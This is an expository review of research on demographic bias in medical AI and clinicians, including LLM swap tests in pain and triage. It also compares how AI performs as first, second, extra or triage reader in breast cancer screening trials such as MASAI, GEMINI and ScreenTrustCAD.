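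Training data are one reason AI errors can fall more heavily on some groups of patients than others. Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its total errors, and if few of the images come from one group, errors on that group add little to the total. Developers can collect more varied images, but a hospital can check the result only if it knows which group each patient belongs to. Only one of the three UK screening centres that Oberije and colleagues studied could supply ethnicity data, and 17% of its cases had none.

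Another source is the label, the outcome that developers chose as the right answer. In a 2019 *Science* paper, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined the best-known example, a commercial algorithm that helped select patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of need. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* uses the case to show how such a substitute can carry existing inequality into an algorithm's predictions.

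Suppose two women have equally severe diabetes, but one sees a doctor less often because she can't take time off work. Her care costs less, so an algorithm that uses predicted cost to measure need will rank her as needing less help, even if it predicts cost perfectly. The error comes from training the algorithm to predict cost instead of need.

A diagnosis can be a faulty label in a similar way. If doctors used to miss heart attacks in women, the records list some women as healthy when they had a heart attack. A model trained on those records learns to miss these heart attacks too, and a test against the same records will count its misses as correct answers.

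*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) lists AI models' ability to recognise race in medical images among earlier findings on bias. Deleting race from the record therefore doesn't guarantee that a model ignores it. If scans from one group were labelled "healthy" more often in training, a model that can infer the group may use it as a shortcut, as the biased model in Jabbour and colleagues' trial did with age. However, a model that can recognise race doesn't necessarily use it.

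Language models learn from text, some of it written in a health system that has treated patients unequally. They also process the patient's own notes. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) tested nine LLMs on notes with either neutral or stigmatizing wording. All nine tended to recommend less intensive care when the wording was stigmatizing. A dismissive phrase in an old note could therefore affect what an AI recommends years later.

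### Where clinicians' bias comes from, and how researchers measure it

Much of the research on clinicians concerns pain, which has no objective test and so depends heavily on judgment. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reviews studies showing that US patients from racial and ethnic minorities get less pain treatment than White patients. False beliefs are one likely cause. Half of the White medical students and residents in a study by Hoffman and colleagues endorsed false claims about how Black and White people's bodies differ, and these trainees gave a Black patient lower pain ratings.

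Researchers can look for bias in records of real care. In an emergency department study that Young and Matthews cite, men and women had similar pain scores, but 45% of the women received an opioid compared with 56% of the men, and the women waited longer. But *Sex Differences in Time to Triage in the Emergency Department*, which covers more than 30,000 visits to one department in Jerusalem, reports a difference between men and women that was statistically detectable but too small to affect care. Records like these show decisions that affected real patients, though the patients may also have differed in ways nobody recorded.

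The alternative is an experiment in which clinicians assess the same case with the patient's identity changed. A doctor who saw both versions might guess the purpose, so researchers often show each doctor one version and compare the two groups. This can reveal an average bias but little about any individual doctor. Language models don't have this limitation. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* points out that nobody can observe how the same human patient would have fared with a different identity, but researchers can give a model both versions and compare its answers.

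### Changing only the patient's identity

In a swap test, researchers change the patient's stated race, sex, income or housing and keep the rest of the case the same. They can detect unequal treatment without knowing the correct answer. But a changed answer is not always an error, since a doctor may have good reason not to discharge a homeless patient with instructions to rest in bed. Swap tests also miss some bias. A model that overlooks heart attacks with unusual symptoms will do worse for any group that has those symptoms more often, even if changing the stated identity doesn't change its answers.

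In one of the largest swap tests, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. According to *AI health literacy*, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments when the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, and more often recommended advanced imaging when the patient had a high income. All nine models showed these patterns, which remained after correction for the number of statistical tests.

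The extra imaging for richer patients looks like a familiar inequality. The models also recommended more intervention for Black patients, which is the opposite of the human record on pain. This can also do harm, since unnecessary invasive procedures carry risks. The study used written cases, and Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that the team planned to simulate longer conversations and pilot models in hospitals next.

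Two 2026 studies of newer models found much less demographic bias. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 286 published radiology cases. They presented each case with four races or ethnicities and both sexes, using either the images or a written description of them. The cases have known answers, so the study measured differences in accuracy as well as changes in the answer.

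Horiuchi and colleagues found 14 statistically significant differences, 10 between races and 4 between sexes, and concluded that the models are biased. But they made 216 comparisons between races and, by the study's design, 72 between sexes, without correcting for the number. At the usual 5% threshold, about 14 of 288 comparisons would be significant by chance. GPT-5's accuracy with written descriptions stayed between 80.5% and 82.3% for every identity and prompt. No differences were significant when the prompt asked the models to think step by step, but this is weak evidence that the prompt reduces bias, because there were so few significant differences overall.

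Young and Matthews corrected for this problem. They tested 24 configurations of 17 models on six pain cases of their own and 50 from the existing Q-Pain set. They either stated the patient's race and sex or suggested them through a name, in case an explicit label made a model respond more cautiously. None of 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after correction across the whole study. A few were significant after a weaker correction within one model, and these favoured Black patients.

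Their pain ratings give fairly good evidence of equal treatment. In nearly all of the Q-Pain comparisons, the data ruled out a difference of more than a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. The evidence on opioids is weaker, because in the first part of the study, which tested four models on the six cases, the data could not rule out a difference of about 20 percentage points.

The audit also measured how often a model changed its answer when nothing about the patient had changed, which few earlier audits did. The model Gemma 3 reversed its decision on strong opioids in 17.9% of pairs of runs on an identical prompt, and in 19.3% of pairs when the patient's identity differed. Because these rates are so close, the 19.3% is much weaker evidence of bias than it would seem on its own.

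A single name can also skew an audit's results. Gemma 3 seemed to rate pain slightly higher for every other group than for White men, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. An audit that used only that name for White men might have reported a group difference.

The choice of model mattered much more than the patient's identity. The same White man received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

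These results come from one prompt that required answers in a fixed format. In an early version, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time, so their answers could not show bias. Young and Matthews stored the models' written reasons but did not analyse them. *Beyond Accuracy* warns that bias can appear in written reasons even when the answer stays the same, for example if a model adds an assumption about whether the patient takes her medicine.

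Other tests have found larger effects, mostly in triage. Young and Matthews' earlier audit of five commercial models found that changing the patient's gender changed the triage decision in 9.9–43.8% of cases, depending on the model. Young and Matthews also report that *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found gaps when it examined combinations of sex and race in triage. Another triage audit in the same review found that psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that income, insurance, sex and ethnicity were among the main sources of bias.

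Current models may therefore be less biased by race than by homelessness or mental illness. This may be because developers train them to be careful about race and sex but give less attention to other characteristics. But the studies used different models and tasks, so this explanation is a guess.

### Clinicians and models on the same swapped cases

To learn whether AI and human errors fall on the same groups of patients, researchers need to test AI and clinicians on the same cases, with the patient's group swapped between versions. Few studies have done this, and they used models from 2023 or early 2024.

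For *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses*, Kim, Cai and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard 19 vignettes that clinicians had answered in earlier studies. Those studies were designed so that the patient's identity should not affect the standard of care. In one vignette, 52% of clinicians recommended clot-dissolving treatment for a Black man and 48% for a White man, while one chatbot recommended it only for the White man. In another, about 43% of clinicians recommended the acne drug isotretinoin for a man and about a quarter for a woman. Both chatbots ranked it first for the man but not for the woman.

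The first result might be noise, because Kim, Cai and colleagues kept only the first response to each version, and Young and Matthews' results show how much a model's answer can vary between runs. The second result looks like a shared bias, although some of the difference may reflect caution, because isotretinoin causes birth defects.

Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, repeated Hoffman's experiment with GPT-4 and Gemini Pro and compared the models with 222 medical students and residents, each of whom had rated the pain of one Black and one White patient. For each trainee, they gave the models a prompt with that trainee's age, sex and year of training.

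Neither the trainees nor the models rated pain differently by race overall. The trainees endorsed 12% of the false claims about biology, GPT-4 9% and Gemini Pro 24%. Where false beliefs were more common, Black patients were less likely to get a high pain rating, and Deb and Rodman found no difference between humans and models in this association. The estimates were extremely imprecise, so this is weak evidence that humans and models share the bias.

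In the third study, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), Goh, Bunning and colleagues also tested what happens when doctors see the AI's advice. They showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient with chest pain. Half saw a White man and half a Black woman, both actors reading the same script. The physicians answered four questions, consulted GPT-4 after each one, and could then change their answer.

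| | White man | Black woman | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing GPT-4's advice | 47% | 63% | 16 points |
| Correct after seeing it | 65% | 80% | 15 points |

The advice helped both patients about equally, so the gap between them stayed almost the same. The White man fared worse, the reverse of what an earlier study with the same videos had found. Goh, Bunning and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching. With one case and 25 physicians in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate change in the gap.

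GPT-4's suggestions stayed similar whichever race or gender the researchers stated. If every physician had copied those suggestions, the gap would have disappeared. An even-handed AI does not necessarily remove clinicians' existing bias, because they may follow its suggestions only part of the time.

None of these studies counted how often clinicians and models failed the same individual patients. Two readers with identical gaps may still miss different patients within the group, in which case a second opinion could help some of them.

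### From chest X-rays to mammograms

In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported that AI systems for chest X-rays were more likely to label ill patients as healthy when those patients came from under-served groups. The finding made subgroup results an expected part of evaluating medical AI, but it concerns older classifiers, so it can't show how a current product performs.

ARIES, a larger and more recent study by Oberije and colleagues, tested a commercial AI product on 306,839 mammograms taken between 2017 and 2021. The researchers calculated what would have happened if the AI had served as the second reader whenever it agreed with the first, and a second human had read the rest. The table shows cancers detected per 1,000 screenings.

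| Group | Two human readers | AI as second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 60 and over | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| Less dense breasts | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Dense breasts | 8.9 | 8.8 |
| White | 9.9 | 9.6 |
| Non-White | 8.0 | 7.9 |

Detection fell slightly in every group, but always by less than the researchers' limit of a 5% relative loss. The share of recalled women who had cancer rose in every group. With the AI, the differences between groups therefore persisted but did not noticeably widen.

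The figures do not show whether those differences reflect bias. Older women have more cancers detected because they get more cancer. The lower detection rate among non-White women could mean that fewer of them had cancer or that readers missed more of their cancers, and the rate alone can't distinguish between the two. A false negative rate would, but calculating it requires knowing how many cancers were missed.

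Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, partly fill this gap. The AI flagged 41% of the mammograms that preceded one. The share ranged from 33% to 47% across subgroups and was highest in dense breasts. So in every subgroup, the AI would have drawn attention to some cancers that two human readers had passed over, but would have missed more than half. Some of the cancers may not have been visible yet, and a human might not have acted on a flag.

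The evidence on ethnicity is the thinnest. It comes from one London programme, and the comparison combines Asian, Black and mixed or other ethnicities, which could hide a worse result for one of them. Some of the researchers also work for the companies behind the AI.

### One bias everywhere, or many different ones

Some people would worry more about a biased model than about an average clinician who is equally biased. Young and Matthews warn that the model could repeat the same disparity in every encounter, without the variation that makes one clinician's bias noticeable. A patient whose doctor dismisses her pain can try another doctor, but if every hospital uses the same model, she may get the same answer there. Young and Matthews cite the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied as a case where bias affected millions of patients.

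This argument probably overstates how much clinicians' biases vary. A meta-analysis of twenty years of US research found that minority patients received less pain treatment across settings and types of pain. If many doctors have learned the same false beliefs, seeing another doctor won't reliably help. Models also differ from one another, as the range from 6% to 93% for the high opioid dose shows, although they share many of their errors.

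One counterargument is that a model's bias is easier to find and correct than a doctor's. Young and Matthews analysed 58,080 responses and paid $14.68 for those they bought from commercial services. Nobody could test thousands of doctors on the same swapped cases so cheaply. A developer who finds a problem can also fix it for every user at once. For instance, replacing cost with a better measure of need would change how the algorithm ranks patients everywhere it is used.

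An audit can also go out of date. When Goh, Bunning and colleagues repeated their chest pain case in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended a stress test within a few days, whereas the year before it had sent the patient to the emergency department. Hospitals increasingly run their own copies of models, which developers can't update centrally. Young and Matthews therefore recommend testing each configuration that a hospital uses.

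The reply is strongest for biases that a swap test can reveal. Biases from unrepresentative data or a bad label are harder to find, because the auditor needs reliable diagnoses for enough patients in each group. Audits also protect patients only if someone runs them, which is why subgroup results matter when regulators decide whether to approve a tool.

### How the order of opinions affects bias

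When the AI goes first, its bias can influence clinicians before they have formed a view. Jabbour and colleagues tested part of this effect in a trial and found that clinicians became less accurate when they saw predictions from deliberately biased models. It is an inference that an LLM's bias about race, income or housing would widen the gap in treatment between real patients. Deb and Rodman raise this possibility but did not study how a model changes clinicians' behaviour.

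When the AI gives the second opinion, the clinician's bias can reach the model. For example, a doctor who suspects that a man with sickle cell disease is exaggerating his pain might write that he "claims" severe pain, propose a mild painkiller, and ask the model for its opinion. In experiments, stigmatizing notes moved models towards less intensive care, and Lopez and colleagues showed that a clinician's own answer can reappear as the model's analysis. The last step, in which the doctor takes the reply as confirmation and undertreats the man, is an inference.

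Withholding her answer from the model would block only part of this route, because the model would still see the wording of the note. Answering first also doesn't remove the clinician's own bias from her initial judgment. In Goh, Bunning and colleagues' trial, the advice came second and the gap between the two patients barely changed, but no group saw the advice first, so the trial can't show whether the order mattered. Everett and colleagues varied the order but not the patient's identity. A trial that varied both could show whether either order narrows the gap.

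## AI as first, second or extra reader in breast screening

Breast screening provides the best evidence on how an AI's position affects the outcome. Most European countries use double reading, according to *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, so researchers can try an AI in several positions without much change to the routine. Screening finds roughly 5 to 10 cancers per 1,000 women, so a study needs tens of thousands of women to detect a modest difference. Screening programmes are large enough to supply them, and the biggest trial enrolled more than 100,000 in 20 months.

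Many screening mistakes also come to light later, because some missed cancers are diagnosed before the next round, as interval cancers. Counting these is a useful check on detection figures, because an AI could raise the number of cancers found by flagging ones that would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis), which would not reduce interval cancers. Not every interval cancer results from a mistake, but those that don't should be about equally common in both groups of a randomised trial.

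### One mammogram in each workflow

Suppose a 58-year-old woman has a small cancer that appears on her mammogram only as a faint distortion. In Germany, two radiologists read her four images independently, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes. If either is suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist, and the programme recalls her if the suspicion persists. If both overlook the distortion, she gets the all-clear. British centres call the discussion step arbitration. Some use it only when the two readers disagree, others for every woman whom either reader would recall.

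Now suppose that an AI would flag the distortion. What happens next depends on the AI's position.

- AI replaces the second reader: the flag conflicts with the first radiologist's reading, so the case goes to arbitration, where a panel can recall the woman or overrule the AI. The programme saves one human reading per woman but needs more arbitration. It also loses any cancer that only the second radiologist would have seen.
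- AI as extra reader: both radiologists read the mammogram without seeing the AI's result and clear the woman. The flag then sends her images to a further review. The AI can't lose a cancer that the radiologists have found, but it always adds work.
- AI triage: the AI scores the mammogram before anyone reads it. A high score sends it to two radiologists, who may also see the AI's mark on the distortion. A low score would have sent it to one radiologist, with nobody to catch her mistake.
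- AI as first reader: a radiologist opens the mammogram with the AI's box already drawn around the distortion. She can accept the box, dismiss it or add her own, and her decision is final.

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies covering about a million screens and grouped them by workflow. Triage found about as many cancers as double reading (risk ratio 1.02), with 11% fewer recalls. Replacing the second reader with AI also kept detection about the same (0.98), but its effect on recalls was unclear (confidence interval from 10% fewer to 39% more). The workflows were tested in different studies, with different AI systems and thresholds, so the differences between their results may have little to do with the AI's position. Most of the studies simulated the AI's effect using old mammograms, so they could not measure how radiologists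 would react to it.

### MASAI tested triage and marks together

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The AI, Transpara, gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. The score determined how many radiologists read the mammogram and whether they saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas.

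| AI risk score | Radiologists | AI marks shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | No |
| 8–9 | One | Yes |
| 10 | Two | Yes |

The scores are meant to divide mammograms into ten groups of similar size, so about one in ten should score 10. For every 100 women, radiologists would then make 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%. The trial's actual reduction was 44%.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

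| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher with AI. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported screening narrowly met the criterion for non-inferiority. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference of 11 interval cancers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

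The increase in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but most of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening rather than from the drop in cancers diagnosed between screenings (interval cancers). The trial measured sensitivity as the share of all known cancers that screening found, counting interval cancers as missed. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76, while the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity in the AI group would still have been 78%.

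Chance differences between the groups may explain some of the remaining 65 or so cancers. The rest could be either cancers that would have turned up at the next screening or cancers that might never have caused harm. AI-supported screening found the first kind a year or two earlier, which may have made treatment easier. The gain in sensitivity was in invasive cancers, which is somewhat reassuring because non-invasive cancers most often raise concerns about overdiagnosis. Interval cancers in the AI group also included fewer large tumours (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 compared with 59), though Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive. Comparing the two groups at their next screening would help show how many of the extra cancers were early finds.

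MASAI can't show how much triage and concurrent advice each contributed to its results, because it tested them together. The AI group differed from the other group both in the number of readers and in whether they saw the AI's marks. The marks may have helped radiologists find more cancers while triage only reduced their workload, or triage may also have helped them find cancers by letting them concentrate on the mammograms that most needed attention. To separate these effects, a trial would need one group with triage but no marks and another with marks but two readers for every mammogram.

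In the MASAI trial, the AI also gave a first opinion, since radiologists could see its output before forming their own. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, describe this as an intentional "beneficial bias": a low score should make radiologists less likely to raise a false alarm, and a high score should make them less likely to miss a cancer. The trial made use of the anchoring that other researchers try to prevent. That is a reasonable risk if the scores are good, and the trial's results suggest that it worked overall. But if a cancer got a low score, only one radiologist would read the mammogram, and that radiologist would have reason to expect it to be normal.

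ScreenPoint Medical makes Transpara. The trial's listed funding sources are the Swedish Cancer Society, the Confederation of Regional Cancer Centres and Swedish government funds for clinical research.

### What an extra reader finds

Using AI as an extra reader shows more clearly what it adds, because the radiologists have already committed to an answer without it. In 2023, the GEMINI study in Grampian, Scotland, used an AI called Mia as an extra reader. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on 10,889 women, all of whom received routine double reading.

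Routine screening found cancer in 106 of the women. The AI flagged 1,345 women whom routine screening had not recalled. Two or three senior readers reviewed each of these cases with the AI's marks and recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. This part of the study was live, so these were real diagnoses. They increased the number of cancers found by 10.4%, and seven of the 11 were invasive.

Four of the 11 cancers had already gone to arbitration, which means that one of the two radiologists had wanted to recall the woman and a third reader had decided against it. The AI's flag prompted another review. An extra opinion can therefore help even when it repeats one reader's view.

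The reviewers dismissed 96% of the flagged cases, most of them within 30 seconds. They made just over half of the dismissals because the images showed no notable change from the woman's earlier mammograms. The AI had only the current images, so it couldn't make this comparison. Reviewers still found three of the 11 cancers in 30 seconds or less.

Lehnen and colleagues tested Transpara in the same position in Germany, with 15,356 women. It detected 10 cancers beyond the 105 that double reading found, a gain of 9.5%. This gain was almost the same as in GEMINI, but the extra work was quite different.

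| | GEMINI | Lehnen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cases for review | 1,345 | 861 |
| Extra recalls | 55 | 149 |
| Extra cancers | 11 | 10 |
| Extra recalls per extra cancer | 5 | 15 |

The German panels recalled about 17% of the extra cases, compared with 4% in GEMINI. The table shows that the number of healthy women called back depends heavily on the people who review the flags, as well as on the AI. The studies differ in AI, threshold and screening programme, so the table can't be used to judge which panels had the better policy.

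The German study also suggests that the AI and the radiologists tended to find different cancers. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type that usually grows slowly. The AI missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, and four of these were triple-negative, an aggressive type. If that pattern held, replacing a radiologist with AI could mean missing some dangerous cancers and finding less dangerous ones instead. But the numbers are tiny, and in MASAI the group with fewer human readings had fewer aggressive interval cancers. Lehnen and colleagues note that current literature does not support this concern.

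Neither study has results on interval cancers yet, so nobody knows how many cancers both the AI and the radiologists missed, or whether finding more cancers at screening will lead to fewer interval cancers later. The German study lists only clinical and academic affiliations for its four authors. Staff of Kheiron Medical Technologies, which makes Mia, and of DeepHealth, another company, co-wrote the GEMINI paper. De Vries and colleagues ran the analysis in a secure workspace that the vendor could not enter, although it could check the results in a separate one.

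### GEMINI's simulated workflows

The AI in GEMINI also processed the other mammograms in the background, so De Vries and colleagues could calculate what would have happened under other workflows. They compared 17 workflows in all and had specified every one before collecting data, which prevented them from searching afterwards for one with favourable results.

GEMINI uses "triage" differently from MASAI. As in Oberije and colleagues' simulation, the AI replaces the second reader only when it agrees with the first radiologist. In one version, that can be agreement either to recall the woman or to clear her. In the other, called "triage negatives", the AI replaces the second reader only when both clear her, and a second radiologist reads everything else. The table compares five of the workflows with routine double reading.

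| Workflow | Human readings | Recalls | Cancers found | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra reader, threshold used in the clinic | +6% | +11.3% | 11 more | Live |
| Extra reader, stricter threshold | +4% | +9.3% | 10 more | Simulated |
| Triage, strictest threshold | −44% | −5.8% | 1 fewer | Simulated |
| Triage negatives | −37% | −12.2% | Same | Simulated |
| Triage negatives plus extra reader | −31% | −0.8% | 11 more | Part live, part simulated |

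The triage negatives strategy reduces recalls because a second radiologist raises false alarms as well as finding cancers. If the first radiologist and the AI both find nothing, the woman has no second human reading that could send her to arbitration. In this sample, the strategy would have missed none of the 106 cancers found by routine screening. But with so few cancers, it could miss nearly 3% of cancers overall and still miss none here.

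"Same" also has a narrow meaning here, because the simulation can count only cancers that someone found in 2023 and that another workflow would have missed. The three years of follow-up for interval cancers matter because they can reveal cancers that every workflow missed.

The last row shows the workflow that de Vries and colleagues chose in advance as the main one. It appears to find more cancers with no more recalls and 31% less reading, but that saving assumes that one person reviews each case flagged by the AI. In the live part of the study, two or three people did so, which reduces the saving to 25% with two reviewers or 19% with three. One reviewer might not have found all 11 cancers.

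The simulations also assume that radiologists would read the same way if they knew the AI was the only other reader. They might become more careful because no colleague would be checking, or less careful because they trusted the AI. MASAI's 44% reduction in reading workload is stronger evidence because its radiologists worked under the new arrangement.

GEMINI also left out many women for whom an AI-based workflow might not have worked. A fault in an old computer system kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the AI. Detection and recall rates were similar with and without the fault. The AI could not process another 1,260 examinations because they fell outside its intended use. A programme would still need two radiologists for those women, so its overall savings and gains would be smaller than those in the table.

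### When the AI reads first

In the workflows above, when readers disagree about a mammogram, they usually get another human opinion. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), a team in Strasbourg, tested a simpler arrangement in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. One radiologist saw the first reader's marks and made the final decision. The team compared using an AI as the first reader with using another radiologist.

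The study used old mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and an AI called Breast-SlimView drew boxes around suspicious areas. Four other radiologists then read all the mammograms with a first reader's boxes already on them. The researchers randomly decided whether the boxes came from the AI or a radiologist, and whether to tell the second reader whose they were. The AI's boxes looked like the radiologists' boxes.

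| | AI first | Radiologist first |
|---|---|---|
| First reader's accuracy | 74.0% | 84.5% |
| Final accuracy | 80.8% | 85.0% |
| Final sensitivity | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| Final specificity | 79.5% | 83.6% |

The paper's abstract gives the AI's own specificity as 79.5%, but the results section gives it as 71.5%. The higher figure is the specificity of the final decisions when the AI read first and second readers then removed many of its false alarms. The abstract also presents the sensitivity and accuracy of those final decisions as the AI's own, which makes the AI look better than it was and obscures how much the second readers contributed. They raised accuracy by almost 7 points when they read after the AI, but by only half a point when they read after a radiologist.

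Some of that difference arises because the AI made more mistakes for radiologists to correct. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues therefore also compared AI and human first readings that were equally right or wrong, and concluded that radiologists were about twice as likely to overturn an incorrect AI reading as an incorrect human one. That figure is an odds ratio for a correct final decision (2.1, confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15), so the difference in probability is probably smaller than "twice as likely" suggests.

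This looks like the opposite of automation bias, and the researchers attribute it to healthy scepticism. Telling the second readers who had read first seemed to help, as they corrected an error in 19.1% of readings when they knew, compared with 13.6% when they did not. They had also received a summary of the AI's accuracy and common failures, whereas Dratsch and colleagues had first led their radiologists to trust the AI.

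But scepticism may not be the whole explanation, because the AI's mistakes may also have been easier to spot. The second readers rejected 63% of its false alarms over large, harmless calcifications, but only 21% of those over benign masses. A radiologist is unlikely to mark an obviously harmless calcification. Her false alarms are more often findings that would also fool a colleague, which may be why the colleague corrects fewer of them.

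The second readers also rejected 13 of the roughly 150 cancers that the AI had marked correctly, but none that a radiologist had marked. In six of the 13 cases they did not know whether the marks came from the AI, so distrust of AI can't fully explain the rejections. Most of the 13 were small masses or subtle asymmetries, and the AI's many false marks may have distracted readers from the correct ones.

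The lower final accuracy is poor evidence against letting AI read first in general. In both groups the second reader was a radiologist who could see the first reader's marks, so the study compared two kinds of first reader and didn't test the AI in any other position. The researchers set the AI's threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity, and at that setting it raised far more false alarms than the radiologists did. An AI with fewer false alarms might have done as well as a human first reader.

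Screening results also depend on the kind of cases readers expect. More than a third of the women in this study had cancer, compared with about one in 100 in GEMINI, and readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison. Even after the researchers adjusted for the number of cancers, the readers would have recalled 208 of every 1,000 women with AI first and 168 with a radiologist first, compared with about 45 in routine screening in GEMINI. One author works for Hera-MI, which makes the AI.

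A threshold that suits one clinic may not suit another, or even the same clinic a few years later. GEMINI's AI flagged 14.6% of mammograms, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same centre, possibly because of a software change in the X-ray machines. The vendor had recommended resetting the threshold, but there was no time. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google also needed to reset the threshold when it tried its AI at 12 British sites. A hospital that copies the workflow of a successful trial may therefore get more false alarms or more misses than the trial did.

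### When panels overrule the AI

Most screening workflows end with people deciding whether to act on a flag. If they usually reject flags raised only by the AI, its ability to detect extra cancers makes little difference.

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of about 55,000 women, two radiologists and an AI, Lunit's Insight MMG, read every mammogram independently. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. The result met the trial's test for non-inferiority.

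*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) later examined what happened when a flag reached the consensus discussion.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Cases discussed | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 |
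| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 |

A flag from one radiologist was three times as likely to lead to a recall as a flag from the AI alone, yet the AI's flags led to the discovery of twice as many cancers. The third and fourth rows differ even more. When both radiologists flagged a mammogram and the AI did not, the panels recalled 360 women and found nine cancers. When the AI and one radiologist flagged it, the panels recalled fewer women and found 61 cancers.

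Panels recalled 86 of the women whom only the AI had flagged, and 22% of those 86 had cancer. This doesn't prove that panels should have recalled many more, since the 1,800 women they didn't recall may all have been healthy. The recalls after human flags are stronger evidence of a poor policy, because there the outcome is known. Panels recalled 360 women whom two radiologists had flagged, and 351 of them did not have cancer.

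Finding out which cancers panels miss when they reject the AI's flags takes years of follow-up. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used old mammograms from two London centres. They had 39 months of follow-up for 45,602 women, so they already knew who had developed cancer in that time. They replaced the original second reader with Google's AI and asked 22 mammogram readers, working in pairs, to arbitrate 8,732 cases under each centre's usual rules.

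Before arbitration, the AI seemed likely to lead to many earlier diagnoses. The counts below, calculated from the published percentages, show how many women later diagnosed with cancer were flagged by at least one reader, and how many of those women the pairs of readers then recalled.

| Cancers diagnosed later | Flagged by a radiologist or the AI | Recalled after arbitration | Flagged by either of two humans | Recalled after arbitration |
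|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers (136) | 44 | 12 | 21 | 8 |
| Found at the next screening (235) | 80 | 19 | 30 | 13 |

With the AI as second reader, 124 of these cancers had been flagged when they reached the pairs for arbitration, but only 31 led to a recall. With two human readers, 51 had been flagged and 21 led to a recall. Arbitration reduced the AI's lead from 73 cancers to 10. Overall sensitivity after arbitration was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% with two humans. These figures are low because every cancer found in the following three years was counted as a miss.

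Among the women the AI had flagged, the pairs recalled 25% of those who would later be diagnosed with cancer and 26% of those who were healthy. On these difficult mammograms, they were hardly better than chance at telling a useful flag from a false alarm. They did much better on cancers that the original screening had found, recalling more than nine in ten.

The readers don't deserve all the blame for this. They overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI, and Warren and colleagues knew the cancer's location in 84 of these. In 36 of the 84, the AI had marked the wrong place, so a reader who examined the marked area would have been right to see no cancer there. In another 20, it had marked both the cancer and harmless areas. The readers also had to find a few hundred cancers among more than 8,000 cases without any, and they correctly rejected 2,307 of the AI's false alarms.

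Earlier mammograms seem to have influenced readers' decisions to overrule the AI, as they did in GEMINI. They were available for 75% of the 93 overruled cases but only about half of all the cases arbitrated with the AI. An area that has looked the same for three years is usually harmless, so readers had good reason to dismiss it, although they will sometimes miss a slow-growing cancer this way. They also knew that the AI had not used the earlier images. In a survey after the study, 15 of 21 readers said they only "somewhat trusted" the AI.

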